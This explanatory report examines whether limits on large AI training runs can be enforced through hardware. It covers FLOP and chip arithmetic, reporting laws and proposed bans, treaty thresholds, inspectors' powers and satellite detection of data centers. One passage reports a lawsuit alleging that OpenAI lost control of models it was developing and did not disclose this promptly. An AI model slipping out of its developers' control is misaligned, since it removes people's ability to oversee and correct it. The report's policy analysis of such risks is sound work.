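# Limits on large AI training runs and whether the hardware makes them enforceable

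## What does a large training run need, and why does that interest regulators?

Compute governance is the regulation of artificial intelligence through the hardware it runs on. To build one of the most capable AI models, a company needs thousands of specialized processors working together for weeks or months, and enough electricity for a town. These leave physical traces that software does not. Many proposals for controlling AI development therefore assume that a government or an international body could enforce its rules by counting processors, finding the buildings that house them and checking what they compute. This assumption is plausible for very large computations but doubtful for small ones, so enforcement depends largely on where the line between them falls.

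### What happens in a training run

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, which a computer adjusts until the model does well on its training examples. A training run is the computation that adjusts these numbers, whether to produce a new model or to substantially improve an existing one. Engineers measure its size in FLOP, short for floating-point operations. One FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, such as an addition or a multiplication, and the total for a run is its training compute. FLOP per second, or FLOP/s, measures speed. The totals are so large that people write them as powers of ten, and raising the exponent by one means ten times as much arithmetic.

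GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, likely took around 2×10²⁵ FLOP to train, according to *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* by Epoch AI, a research group that publishes data on AI models and hardware. The first model that Epoch AI placed above 10²⁶ FLOP was xAI's Grok-3, in February 2025. By extrapolation, the group expected about 30 such models by the start of 2027.

This work is done on AI chips, which are designed to perform enormous numbers of operations at the same time. Google makes one family, the TPU, for its own use. The usual standard for comparison is Nvidia's H100, which came out in 2022 at about $34,000. Any collection of AI chips can be measured in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same computing power. By late 2025 the five largest chip designers had shipped roughly 20 million AI chips, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*.

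Most of these chips sit in data centers, which are buildings or groups of buildings that supply them with power, cooling and fast connections to one another. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* estimates that one of the largest, the Stargate Abilene campus in Texas that serves OpenAI, will cost $32 billion, cover an area larger than 450 soccer fields and use as much electricity as the population of Seattle.

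Developers begin with pre-training, a long run over a huge body of text, images or other data. Any further training is called post-training. It includes reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training procedure rewards its successes. Post-training used to take a small fraction of the compute, but developers now rely on it for a growing share of their progress. Running the finished model to produce answers is called inference.

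The same chips can do all of these jobs, so an outside observer who sees a building full of AI chips can tell only that somebody could carry out a training run there. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate by Amazon's cloud business that inference made up 90% of its workload. The figure is a few years old, and the share surely varies by company.

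### Three kinds of rule

Limits on training runs are the rules best suited to enforcement through hardware. They set a compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which a ban or a legal duty applies. The European Union's AI Act, for example, attaches extra duties to models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Certification rules require a developer to obtain approval or an outside assessment before training, using or releasing a system. Data limits restrict training on certain material, such as copyrighted books or the genetic sequences of dangerous viruses.

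All three need verification, a way to check from evidence, rather than the developer's word, that a developer is keeping the rule. For a limit on runs, chips, buildings and electricity bills provide direct evidence of the quantity being limited. Certification depends on how a system behaves, and a data rule on what data went into it, neither of which can be learned from a count of chips. For these two, the hardware could play a smaller role, helping an authority identify which companies are computing on a scale that calls for a closer look.

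### From chips to FLOP

Four numbers fix the size of a run:

training compute = number of chips × peak FLOP/s per chip × utilization × seconds

Utilization is the share of its peak speed that a chip achieves in practice. It is well below 100% because chips spend time waiting for memory and for one another. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a guide to the group's methods, gives 30 to 50% as typical for large runs. The formula is standard. Sevilla, Heim and colleagues present it as one of two ways to estimate a model's training compute, and *Thomson* (2026), a developer's account of its own models, uses the same four factors for the purposes of the EU's AI Act.

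An H100 chip can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second on 16-bit numbers. At 40% utilization, it contributes about 3.1×10²¹ FLOP to a run lasting 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds. Dividing the run's total FLOP by that figure gives the number of chips needed. The table below allows 1 kilowatt (kW) of electricity per chip. Its cost figures use the estimate in Epoch AI's *Methodology* that an AI data center requires about $38 billion of capital per gigawatt (GW) of computing equipment, or about $55,000 per H100 including the building.

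| Training compute | H100s needed for 90 days | Power at 1 kW per chip | Approximate cost to build |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 320 | 0.3 MW | $18 million |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 3,200 | 3 MW | $180 million |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 32,000 | 32 MW | $1.8 billion |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 320,000 | 320 MW | $18 billion |

The top row fits in a large room: 320 chips fill 40 standard servers. The bottom row is a major industrial project.

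The figure of 1 kW per chip is rounded and somewhat low. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (2026) estimates that an H100 draws about 1 kW at the wall socket, adds another 30 to 110% for cooling, and arrives at 26 kW for a group of 16 chips, or about 1.6 kW each. Epoch AI starts from the 10.2 kW rated power of Nvidia's eight-chip server and adds the small cooling overhead of an efficient modern data center, which gives about 1.4 kW per chip. The 10²⁶ run would therefore need roughly 45 to 50 MW at the meter. This correction is too small to raise any row of the table to the level of the next.

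The other assumptions are less certain, and a developer controls most of them. A longer run needs proportionally fewer chips, so the 10²⁵ run could be done with about 800 H100s instead of 3,200 if it lasted a year. Utilization is even harder for an outsider to determine. In *Thomson*, replacing a blanket assumption of 30% with separate figures for each stage of training raised the estimate for the larger model by a factor of about 2.2. If the developer's own accounting can shift that much, an inspector who knows only the number of chips and the dates of a run can estimate little more than a range.

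Another way to estimate training compute is to count the arithmetic from the model's design, which doesn't require knowing utilization. For most language models, training compute is about 6 × the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model) × the number of tokens (the word fragments it trains on). A model with 100 billion parameters that goes once through 17 trillion tokens takes about 10²⁵ FLOP, whatever the hardware. Epoch AI prefers this method when the details are available. But the details come from the developer, so the hardware formula is more useful to a regulator who doubts the developer's word, because some of its terms can be observed from outside.

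*Thomson* also shows how little hardware smaller training runs need. One post-training stage for a small model used 16 of Nvidia's newer B200 chips for just under three hours and took about 10²⁰ FLOP. The full training of the larger model took 4.6×10²³ FLOP, or 88,000 chip-hours, which 41 chips could complete in 90 days.

### The footprint of a fixed threshold shrinks

A FLOP threshold set in law stays fixed while chips improve. The B200, from 2024, performs about 2.25×10¹⁵ operations per second on 16-bit numbers. With B200s, the 90-day run in the 10²⁶ row needs about 14,300 chips instead of 32,000.

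The run also needs less power, but the drop is smaller because each new chip draws more than the old one. Servers built around the GB200, a version of the same chip, draw about 1.9 kW per chip, or 27 MW for the run before cooling. On the same basis, H100 servers would draw 41 MW, calculated from their rated power rather than the rounder figure in the table.

How many chips a run needs also depends on the format of its numbers. Halving the number of bits roughly doubles a chip's speed, and Epoch AI believes that most frontier runs now use 8-bit numbers. With 8-bit numbers, the B200 run would need only about 7,100 chips and 14 MW if utilization held up. Epoch AI counts an 8-bit operation as one FLOP, the same as a 16-bit one, so under a threshold that counts the same way, a run can reach 10²⁶ with less than a quarter of the chips in the table. Part of that gain will not recur because there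 is little room left to shrink the numbers further.

Chips will keep getting faster, however. Epoch AI finds that the performance of a single chip has grown about 1.6-fold per year since 2015. At that pace, the number of chips needed to reach any fixed compute threshold halves about every year and a half.

Frontier training runs are getting easier to see because companies are adding chips faster than the chips improve. According to Epoch AI, the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. A run of any given size is getting harder to see, however, because it needs fewer chips as they improve. The "footprint of AI training" is therefore ambiguous unless the writer specifies which kind of run they mean.

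Not everyone has the newest chips. The Huawei Horinger data center in Inner Mongolia runs on the company's Ascend chips, and Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that it uses 170 MW for the equivalent of 81,000 H100s. That is about 2.1 kW per H100-equivalent, before cooling. A 10²⁶ FLOP training run on such hardware would draw nearly 70 MW. It is therefore harder for a country cut off from the best chips to build large models or hide the attempt.

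### One real site

For comparison, Elon Musk's company SpaceXAI owns a data center called Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*, an entry in the group's public directory, tracks the site through satellite images, company filings and drone footage. Workers began clearing land at the end of February 2025. By that October, the company had its first cluster ready, with about 110,000 GB200 chips (equivalent to 278,000 H100s), 239 MW of computing equipment and a capital cost of around $9.1 billion.

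This is close to the bottom row of the table. Under the same assumptions, the first cluster alone could complete about 9×10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days. It cost about 60% of what 278,000 H100s would cost at the table's rate, because newer chips do more arithmetic per dollar. It went from cleared ground to operation in under eight months.

The site has kept growing. In August 2026 it had 946 MW of computing equipment, at a cost of $35.8 billion. By the end of November, Epoch AI put it at 1,246 MW and 1.475 million H100-equivalents, making it the largest site in Epoch AI's data. For comparison, San Diego uses about 800 MW on average, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*. If one developer used the whole site for a single training run, the run could pass 4×10²⁷ FLOP in three months.

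A single training run probably won't use all of Colossus 2, because Anthropic and the coding company Cursor use the site along with SpaceXAI, and a large data center commonly handles many jobs at once. The satellite images give only an upper limit on what the site could do.

### Why hardware, and not data or algorithms

Developers need data, algorithms and compute, along with people who know how to combine them. Sastry and colleagues argue that compute is the ingredient an outside authority can control, because it is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and because very few firms make it. Most later proposals build on this argument, and some treat it as settled. It should still be tested, since each of the four properties holds more firmly in some conditions than in others.

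A large cluster is detectable because it needs a big building, heavy cooling and a grid connection, and its owner usually has to apply for permits. Sastry and colleagues cite an Amazon supercomputer with 20,000 H100s, which would draw more than 25 MW before networking, storage and cooling. They also cite an estimate that only around 140 data centers worldwide were above 100 MW in 2023, which is few enough to check one by one. They acknowledge that an owner might put a data center underground or inside another industrial site, that training spread across many locations could undermine detection, and that finding a data center does not reveal which models are in it. A run of 10²⁷ FLOP clearly fits their description, but it is much less clear that a run of 10²⁵ FLOP does, since it would draw only 3 MW.

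Chips are excludable, meaning that whoever holds them can keep other people from using them. Anyone who wants to run a computation must own chips or rent time on them, and the holder can cut off a renter, if necessary by unplugging the machines. Two people also cannot use the same capacity at once. Data and algorithms are different. Once someone publishes a method, leaks a dataset or makes a trained model's weights public, anyone with a copy can make more for free, and taking down the original does not remove the copies. Sastry and colleagues give the example of the US government's failed attempts in the 1970s to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm. This contrast seems to be the strongest part of the argument, and it holds for a single chip as well as for a hundred thousand. But excludability gives power to whoever holds the chips, so a regulator benefits only if the holder cooperates or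 if the regulator knows where the chips are.

Compute is quantifiable because chips can be counted and have published speeds and memory sizes, whereas the talent of a research team has no comparable measure. But counting chips gives an authority only their capacity. To work out the FLOP used in a particular run, it also needs to know that the chips were training a model, for how long, and at what utilization. In practice, regulators have relied on developers for this information. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviews the arrangements in the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom and finds that none has established an independent technical means of checking whether the compute that developers report is accurate.

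The fourth property is the concentration of the supply chain. One company, TSMC of Taiwan, fabricates nearly all leading-edge AI chips. Three firms make most of the high-bandwidth memory that the chips require, and a single Dutch firm, ASML, makes the most advanced lithography machines, which etch the circuits. An authority that wanted to know about every new chip would need to watch only a handful of factories. This concentration is a feature of the present industry rather than of compute itself, and Huawei's chips, about 6% of the total in 2025, already come through a separate manufacturing chain.

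*To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute* (Heim, Anderljung and Belfield, 2024) argues for regulating compute but acknowledges that the approach weakens as better algorithms and chips lower the cost of reaching any given level of ability. It also warns about specialized models. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins at a superhuman level, took less than 10²³ FLOP to train. By the formula above, four servers with 32 H100s in total could do that in 90 days. AlphaFold 2 is benign, but a model trained with similar compute could be dangerous, and regulators looking only for large data centers would miss it.

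They answer that much depends on which of two reasonable worries the regulator has. If the danger comes from whichever models are the most capable at the time, those models will keep needing the most compute as long as more compute keeps producing better models. A few companies will build them, at sites that are easy to detect. If the danger comes from a fixed level of ability, such as enough to help design a pathogen, the hardware needed to reach it shrinks every year, and the four properties weaken too.

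### What an enforcer has to do

Even with all four properties in place, a rule does not enforce itself. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, break the work into parts. They start from the principle that wherever there is enough computing capacity to violate an agreement, that capacity must be under some form of control. An authority then has three tasks:

- Bring new chips under watch. Every new chip that could contribute to a violation has to end up in a facility that the authority monitors.
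- Find chips that are already hidden. No existing facility above the threshold may remain unknown to the authority.
- Keep watched chips to the rules. No monitored facility may carry out a forbidden run.

The tasks depend on one another. If the authority tracks all new chips, it needs to search for hidden ones only once, when the agreement begins, because the hidden stock will not grow afterward. If it fails to find those chips, it "monitors only the compute that actors choose to show," in the authors' words.

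Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as thresholds come down. The other two tasks have crude last resorts. If an authority cannot keep track of new chips, it can halt production at a small number of factories, and if it cannot tell what a monitored data center is computing, it can cut the power. It has no equivalent for a data center it doesn't know about, and smaller data centers are harder to distinguish from other buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten also compared eight existing proposals and found that most of the attention had gone to controlling chips already under watch, and less to tracking new chips and finding hidden ones.

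Their judgment covers only technical feasibility. It leaves out legal and commercial obstacles, what happens after an authority catches a violator, and consumer graphics chips, which can also do AI work. One last resort, switching off every data center whose work an inspector cannot identify, would mostly shut down services that people are using, judging by the inference figures above.

The footprint table shows roughly how thorough the accounting would have to be. Suppose an authority accounted for 99.9% of the 20 million AI chips shipped by late 2025. If the remaining 20,000 were H100s that one party had gathered in one place, they could complete about 6×10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days, six times the threshold in the EU's AI Act. Reaching 10²⁷ FLOP would take the same chips four years.

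## What limits on training exist, and what has been proposed?

The EU's AI Act does not limit the size of training runs, but it places duties on a company that offers the resulting model in Europe. A company that used those 20,000 missing chips for a secret run of 6×10²⁵ FLOP would therefore not have broken a size limit.

Rules on training fall into three types, from mildest to strictest. A reporting rule lets developers train any model, but above a threshold they must give information to an authority or the public, and usually do some safety work. A permission rule makes developers wait for approval before they train, use or sell a model. A ban forbids training runs above a certain size. No law in force in the European Union or the United States caps the size of a training run or requires a license to begin one. So far, caps appear only in bills and treaty proposals.

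An authority has to detect violations sooner to enforce a ban on training runs than to enforce a reporting rule. If a developer fails to report a run, the authority may find out months later, when the model goes on sale, and can still demand the missing information. A ban is meant to prevent the model from being created, so the authority has to find the run before it ends. Yearly accounts of chip purchases might therefore be good enough to enforce a reporting rule but useless for enforcing a ban.

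### The reporting laws

Under the AI Act, a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP counts as posing "systemic risk" unless its developer can show otherwise. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold, or of learning that it will. It must also test the model, reduce the risks it finds, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents. These duties began to apply in August 2025. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission gained the power to fine developers of such models on August 2, 2026.

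California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, including any later fine-tuning. These developers must publish a report when they release a new model and tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about a critical safety incident within 15 days. If lives are in immediate danger, they must tell an authority within 24 hours. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it.

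New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, resembles the California law but allows only 72 hours to report an incident. It takes effect on January 1, 2027. Illinois has also passed a statute on frontier AI.

| Law | Compute threshold | Enforcer | Largest fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP | European Commission | €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher |
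| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ FLOP | State attorney general | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | 10²⁶ FLOP | State attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

The American fines are small compared with the investment needed for the runs they cover. A $1 million fine is less than 0.1% of the cost of the hardware and buildings for a 90-day run of 10²⁶ FLOP. The European fine increases with revenue, so a company with €10 billion in revenue could owe €300 million.

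Under all three laws, the developer determines for itself whether a run crosses the line. SB 53 doesn't require it to tell the state that a large run has begun. A company that sells a leading model can hardly hide that it trained one, and outsiders can estimate the size of the run, so this is less of a weakness than it seems. Information about what happened inside the company is harder to get. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November 2026. According to Focal News' *California Lawmakers Move to Curb Self-Improving AI with New Oversight Bills* (2026), Bonta accuses the company of losing control of models it was developing and failing to disclose this promptly. If the accusation is right, counting chips would not have revealed the lapse, since OpenAI's data centers were never secret.

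AB 1, a California bill from December 7, 2026, would lower the SB 53 threshold to 10²⁵ FLOP (Mowshowitz 2026, *RTFB*). The smallest covered run would then need a tenth as many chips as it does now.

### A federal duty that lasted fifteen months

President Joe Biden's Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023 and no longer in force, required companies to report their plans for training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP and the results of their safety tests. It also called for cloud providers to identify their customers. *Legal Challenges to Compute Governance* (Bernabei, Baker and Fabrizio, 2024) explains that identifying customers would have shown the government when foreigners were training models in American data centers.

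Another clause required anyone who owned a cluster capable of 10²⁰ FLOP/s in one location to report where it was and how powerful it was. Reaching that threshold takes about 100,000 H100s at their peak 16-bit speed. This was arguably the more useful clause for enforcement, because it would have given the government a list of buildings before anyone used them for a forbidden run. No runs were forbidden at the time, but such a list takes years to compile.

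The Commerce Department proposed a rule in September 2024 to make the reporting regular but did not finalize it. Donald Trump revoked the order when he returned to office on January 20, 2025.

### Bills for a ban or a pause

The most sweeping bill in Congress is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced on September 23, 2026. Joey Cappelletti of the Associated Press reported in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) that it faced long odds in a Republican-controlled Congress that had struggled to agree on much milder rules. The bill will lapse when the next Congress begins on January 3, 2027, and its sponsors would then have to introduce it again.

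According to Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, the Sanders proposal would permanently outlaw superintelligence. It would also immediately halt work on "advanced" systems, meaning those trained with 10²⁵ operations or more, until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had its staff and rules in place. After that, any company building or selling such systems would need a charter from the department.

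The pause is the part of the bill that hardware could help to enforce. A 3 MW site could reach the pause's threshold in 90 days, but a developer could use an existing large data center and finish much sooner. At 40% utilization, the first cluster at Colossus 2 could complete 10²⁵ FLOP in about 25 hours, and the whole site as it stood in November 2026 could do so in under five. The bill would pause development but not existing services, so large data centers would presumably stay open for inference. An authority would then have to find small hidden clusters and also detect when a large, well-known one was used for a day of training.

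Hardware is much less useful for enforcing the permanent ban. The bill defines superintelligence as a system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains, or one that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. It also outlaws any system with one of six "precursor" traits. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), the first of these is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research. The sponsors have said that today's models can automate such research, so Reason concludes that the bill would outlaw systems already in use. Reason is a libertarian magazine and critical of the bill, but its argument rests on the text and the sponsors' own press release, and it looks sound. An inspector would have to test the model to apply this part of the bill, because its power consumption would not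 show whether it has these traits.

The penalties are far heavier than those in any of the reporting laws. Individuals could spend up to 20 years in prison, which the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act Release Summary* compares to the penalty for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. The summary also lists a "corporate death penalty" for companies. Reason notes that the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones. That would make prosecution easier because the government would not have to prove that a developer meant to break the law, though it would still need to know about the training run.

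Sanders had earlier proposed a blunter measure, a bill announced in March 2026 that would halt the construction and upgrading of AI data centers until Congress passed AI legislation (Gizmodo, *Bernie Sanders Introduces Bill to Pause AI Data Center Construction*). A ban on construction is probably the easiest of these rules to check, because anyone with satellite images can see a new building go up. Upgrades are harder to check, because a company can replace old chips with faster ones without changing the outside of the building. The bill also would not limit what developers do with the chips they already have. Colossus 2 alone has enough chips for a larger run than any in the footprint table.

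California lawmakers introduced a package of AI bills on December 7, 2026. KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) reports that the package includes a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI. Mowshowitz identifies SB 11 as the bill that would impose "an outright moratorium". This is evidently State Senator Jerry McNerney's bill, which Focal News says would temporarily pause the development of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems repeatedly design and build better ones. SB 11 is at the very start of the legislative process, since the new session begins in earnest on January 4, 2027, according to White's *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*.

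A pause on self-improvement limits a kind of research that has no typical size. It could be one enormous training run, thousands of small experiments, or a model writing code for the company's engineers. The last is inference, and from outside it looks like any other customer's work. A law would have to define which activities count, and the federal bill is a poor precedent. Reason found that it uses the term "recursive self-improvement" once, without defining it.

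Legislators still seem to be moving in this direction. Casar told an interviewer in November that a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement would be an important priority in the new Congress. Just before Casar took up the cause, the evaluation group METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as in an earlier period, mostly because of AI's use in research. If the danger comes from that use, a limit on the size of training runs misses part of it. But chips and electricity bills help to measure the size of a run, so the newer proposals give up some of the advantage that made hardware attractive to regulators. SB 27, another of the California bills, keeps part of that advantage by letting the state limit the computing used for research.

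### Four treaty proposals

Proposals for international agreements are more specific about numbers. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight, four of which specify thresholds. All four date from 2025. The strictest is a draft agreement for a coalition led by the United States and China. The other three are a "pause button" proposed by Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, and *Keep the Future Human* by Anthony Aguirre.

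Some limits apply to the total arithmetic in a training run, measured in FLOP. Others apply to computing speed, measured in FLOP/s, and therefore to the hardware. In the table below, chip counts for limits on total arithmetic assume a 90-day run at 40% utilization, as in the previous section. Chip counts for limits on speed assume H100s at their peak 16-bit rate.

| Proposal | Ban on runs above | Ban on speeds above | Monitoring or licensing above |
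|---|---|---|---|
| US–China coalition | 10²⁴ FLOP (320 H100s) | none | 10²² FLOP (about 3 H100s), or 16 H100s of capacity |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ FLOP (3,200 H100s) | none | none |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10²⁷ FLOP (320,000 H100s) | 10¹⁹ FLOP/s (10,000 H100s) | 10²⁵ FLOP, or 10¹⁷ FLOP/s (100 H100s) |
| Aguirre | 10²⁷ FLOP (320,000 H100s) | 10²⁰ FLOP/s (100,000 H100s) | 10²⁵ FLOP, or 10¹⁸ FLOP/s (1,000 H100s) |

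The coalition draft also bans post-training that uses more than 10²³ FLOP, an amount 32 H100s could perform in 90 days. Miotti and colleagues set no fixed compute threshold for post-training, but would require a license for changes that make a model more capable.

The highest and lowest bans are a factor of a thousand apart, as are the bottom and top rows of the footprint table, and they pose very different enforcement problems. Enforcing a ban at 10²⁷ FLOP means watching a few dozen companies and governments at most, while a university or a medium-sized business could afford the $18 million of equipment needed to break a ban at 10²⁴.

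The monitoring level is lower still, at 16 H100s, which fill two standard servers and cost less than $1 million including their share of the building. Sixteen H100s could reach the draft's monitoring threshold of 10²² FLOP in about 18 days, but would need five years to reach the banned 10²⁴. The gap is sensible because an authority that missed one 16-chip cluster would not necessarily have missed a violation, and a cheater would need about 20 such clusters to break the ban in 90 days.

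In *A Narrow Path*, the limit on speed is much tighter than the limit on total compute. A cluster limited to 10¹⁹ FLOP/s would need almost eight years at 40% utilization to reach 10²⁷ FLOP, and in 90 days it could perform only about 3×10²⁵. If the speed limit held, a developer would be unlikely to reach the total limit on a single cluster. Aguirre's two limits are closer together, since a cluster at the maximum speed would reach the maximum total in about nine and a half months.

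Speed limits are also easier to check, because this requires only a count of chips and their published specifications, not the length of a run or its utilization. The drawback is that they would restrict existing data centers regardless of what they are used for. Colossus 2 has about 15 times the speed that Aguirre would allow and about 150 times the limit in *A Narrow Path*. If the limits applied to whole sites, the owner of Colossus 2 would have to divide it up or slow it down, even if it ran only inference.

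Several of these rules set a threshold at 10²⁵ FLOP but attach different consequences to it. Europe requires a report for a run of that size. Aguirre would require a license, as would Miotti and colleagues, while Al Ramiah and colleagues would forbid the run and the Sanders bill would pause it. A ban with a lower threshold leaves more room for algorithms to improve before a permitted run becomes dangerous, though how closely size tracks danger is open to dispute. A lower threshold also means having to find sites a hundred or a thousand times smaller.

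### The powers an enforcer would need

In the United States, a lasting cap on frontier training needs an act of Congress. Biden's executive order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president demand information from industry for national defense. That law was a reasonable basis for a reporting requirement but would be a weak one for a cap. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court ruled that an agency needs clear authorization from Congress before it decides matters of great economic and political significance, and a limit on frontier training would surely qualify. Unlike a cap set by executive order, one set by Congress could not be revoked by a new president alone.

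States can legislate in the meantime, but Congress could stop them. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) describes a bipartisan draft, the Great American AI Act, that would override state laws on AI model development for three years. Nobody has formally introduced it. If it passed as written, it could block the provision in AB 1 that would let a California agency suspend a model's training by emergency order.

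Enforcing a limit on training also depends on what powers inspectors have. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the Supreme Court held that federal safety inspectors need a warrant to enter a workplace if the owner refuses them. The Court has exempted a few closely regulated industries, such as mining and firearms sales, but not data centers. Enforcement would still be possible, because a judge can issue a warrant for a routine inspection without evidence of a crime, provided the agency follows a reasonable plan. But getting a warrant takes time, and a large data center can complete a run of 10²⁵ FLOP in a day. A workable law would probably have to make continuous monitoring a condition of operating a large cluster, so that inspectors would not have to ask for entry each time.

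Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can demand information from a developer, test a model through its interface or its source code, and order the developer to withdraw it from the market. The Act's provisions on these models do not authorize the Commission to enter a data center to count chips.

Confidentiality is harder to settle by statute. Bernabei and colleagues ask who the verifiers would be, why companies should trust them, and how the government would keep the information safe. They suggest that monitoring software on the chips should collect very little, such as whether a run has passed a threshold or snapshots of the model's weights, and never the training data. Whether a run has passed a threshold reveals little. But the weights are the finished product, and a developer might well prefer to hand over its training data, since anyone who obtained a full copy of the weights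 could run the model.

Bernabei and colleagues also recall the 2016 dispute in which the FBI wanted Apple's help breaking into a suspect's iPhone. Apple refused, and the FBI found another way into the phone before a court could rule, so the case never settled whether the government can compel a company to open its own security system. They were still fairly optimistic, partly because the leading AI companies had promised to cooperate with the government. Those promises were voluntary and dealt with sharing safety information, so they are weak evidence of how a company would react to an official who could stop its most valuable project.

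Finally, a developer can avoid a law by training somewhere else. It can get out of reach of a Californian inspector without leaving the country, since Colossus 2 is in Tennessee and the Stargate campus is in Texas. To avoid a national law, it can rent chips abroad. Bernabei and colleagues list France, Saudi Arabia, South Korea, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates among the countries that are building AI industries and may not want to join an American-led regime.

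The AI Act gets around this by regulating access to the European market. A company that wants to sell a model in Europe has the same duties whether it trained the model in Paris or in Abu Dhabi. This works for models on sale but does little about a model that a company trains abroad and keeps for its own use, which is a serious gap if the worry is AI that speeds up AI research. The Sanders bill would go further by making it a crime to fund, possess or internally deploy a forbidden system. An American company that paid for a run overseas might be liable at home, but prosecutors would have to build the case from bank records and witnesses, because the chips would be out of their reach.

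## Could a large data center be hidden?

An authority that cannot send inspectors into another country can still photograph it from orbit, which is probably enough to find the largest data centers. Even a state would have difficulty hiding one with 100,000 H100s. A data center with 1,000 is hard to identify because it has the same kind of cooling equipment as a hospital or a supermarket. The difficult cases for enforcement are sites with around 10,000 H100s. Satellites can usually reveal such a site if nobody disguises it, but a determined owner might be able to hide it, and it could complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in under ten months.

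### What gives a site away

Nearly all the electricity that enters a data center leaves it as heat, which accounts for much of the visible evidence. Epoch AI looks for three features that together distinguish an AI data center from a warehouse or a factory. Cooling units, usually rectangular boxes with fans on top, stand around the building or on its roof. Backup generators, mostly diesel, sit in rows along the walls. A substation connecting the site to the high-voltage grid is normally close by.

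A large data center also leaves records. Its diesel generators pollute the air, so in the United States it normally needs an air quality permit, and the application often includes blueprints, the owner's name and the capacity of each generator. The utility's records show electricity use that hardly changes between day and night, unlike a shop's or an office's. Buying the chips and cooling equipment leaves records too, as does hiring people to build and run the site.

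Not every authority can use all of these methods. Satellites can observe a country without its permission, but flying aircraft over it requires access to its airspace, and getting electricity records requires a cooperative utility. Against a hostile government, an authority would have to rely mostly on satellites and spies.

### From cooling fans to a chip count

Epoch AI usually starts its search for a data center with a news report, a company announcement or a social media post. After reading that Amazon had data centers in Madison County, Mississippi, its researchers scanned images of the county for freshly cleared land. They zoomed in on some likely buildings and recognized the design from an Amazon site in Indiana.

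The next step is to get a sharp image, ideally with pixels no more than 30 centimeters across, and count the cooling units and their fans. A statistical model built from the specifications of hundreds of cooling products then estimates cooling capacity from the number and size of the fans. On one building at Google's data center in Omaha, Nebraska, the researchers counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. The model gave a total capacity of 210.5 MW. A permit for the building lists its cooling water flow as 144,480 gallons per minute. At the industry's standard conversion of about 4.4 kW for every three gallons per minute, that flow implies a capacity of 212 MW.

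The cooling system also has to remove heat from lighting and power supplies, so the researchers divide by an overhead to get the power of the computing equipment alone:

computing power (MW) = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

total site power = computing power × peak PUE

Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the ratio of a site's total power to the power of its computing equipment. Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for very large companies such as Google and 1.4 for most others. Cooling capacity lies between the computing equipment's power and the site's total power, so the computing equipment in the Omaha building would draw between 175 and 210 MW at full load.

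The last step converts power into chips:

number of chips = computing power ÷ (power per chip × server overhead × other equipment overhead)

Satellite images don't show which chips are inside a data center. The researchers infer the type from the owner and the date, assuming that a company installs chips about three months after buying them. A wrong guess can substantially change the estimate of computing power. A building with 180 MW of computing equipment could hold about 124,000 H100s, or about 83,000 GB200 chips with the computing power of 210,000 H100s.

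Epoch AI expects 80% of its estimates of computing power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. In the two cases where it learned the actual cooling capacity, its estimates were almost exact, and in others they were between 77% and 118% of a reference figure. The comparison with reference figures somewhat overstates the model's accuracy, because the researchers had adjusted the model to fit the same data. Still, an error of a factor of 1.4 is tolerable for enforcing a compute threshold, because the length of a run and its utilization are at least as uncertain.

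Misidentifying the equipment causes larger errors. When the researchers mistook air-cooled condensers at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin for cooling towers, the model produced an estimate of 1.5 GW, which is implausible for a building of that size. The model does not work at all on some buildings. Amazon's standard data center has no obvious fans outside, yet it can house tens of thousands of the company's Trainium chips. An owner who wanted to hide a data center might make it at least as hard to assess from outside, since Amazon is not trying to hide these buildings. Epoch AI expects Amazon's design to become less practical as chips pack more power into the same space.

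### Watching a known site

Once an analyst knows where a site is, satellite images are a good check on what its owner says. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compares images with official statements for two sites.

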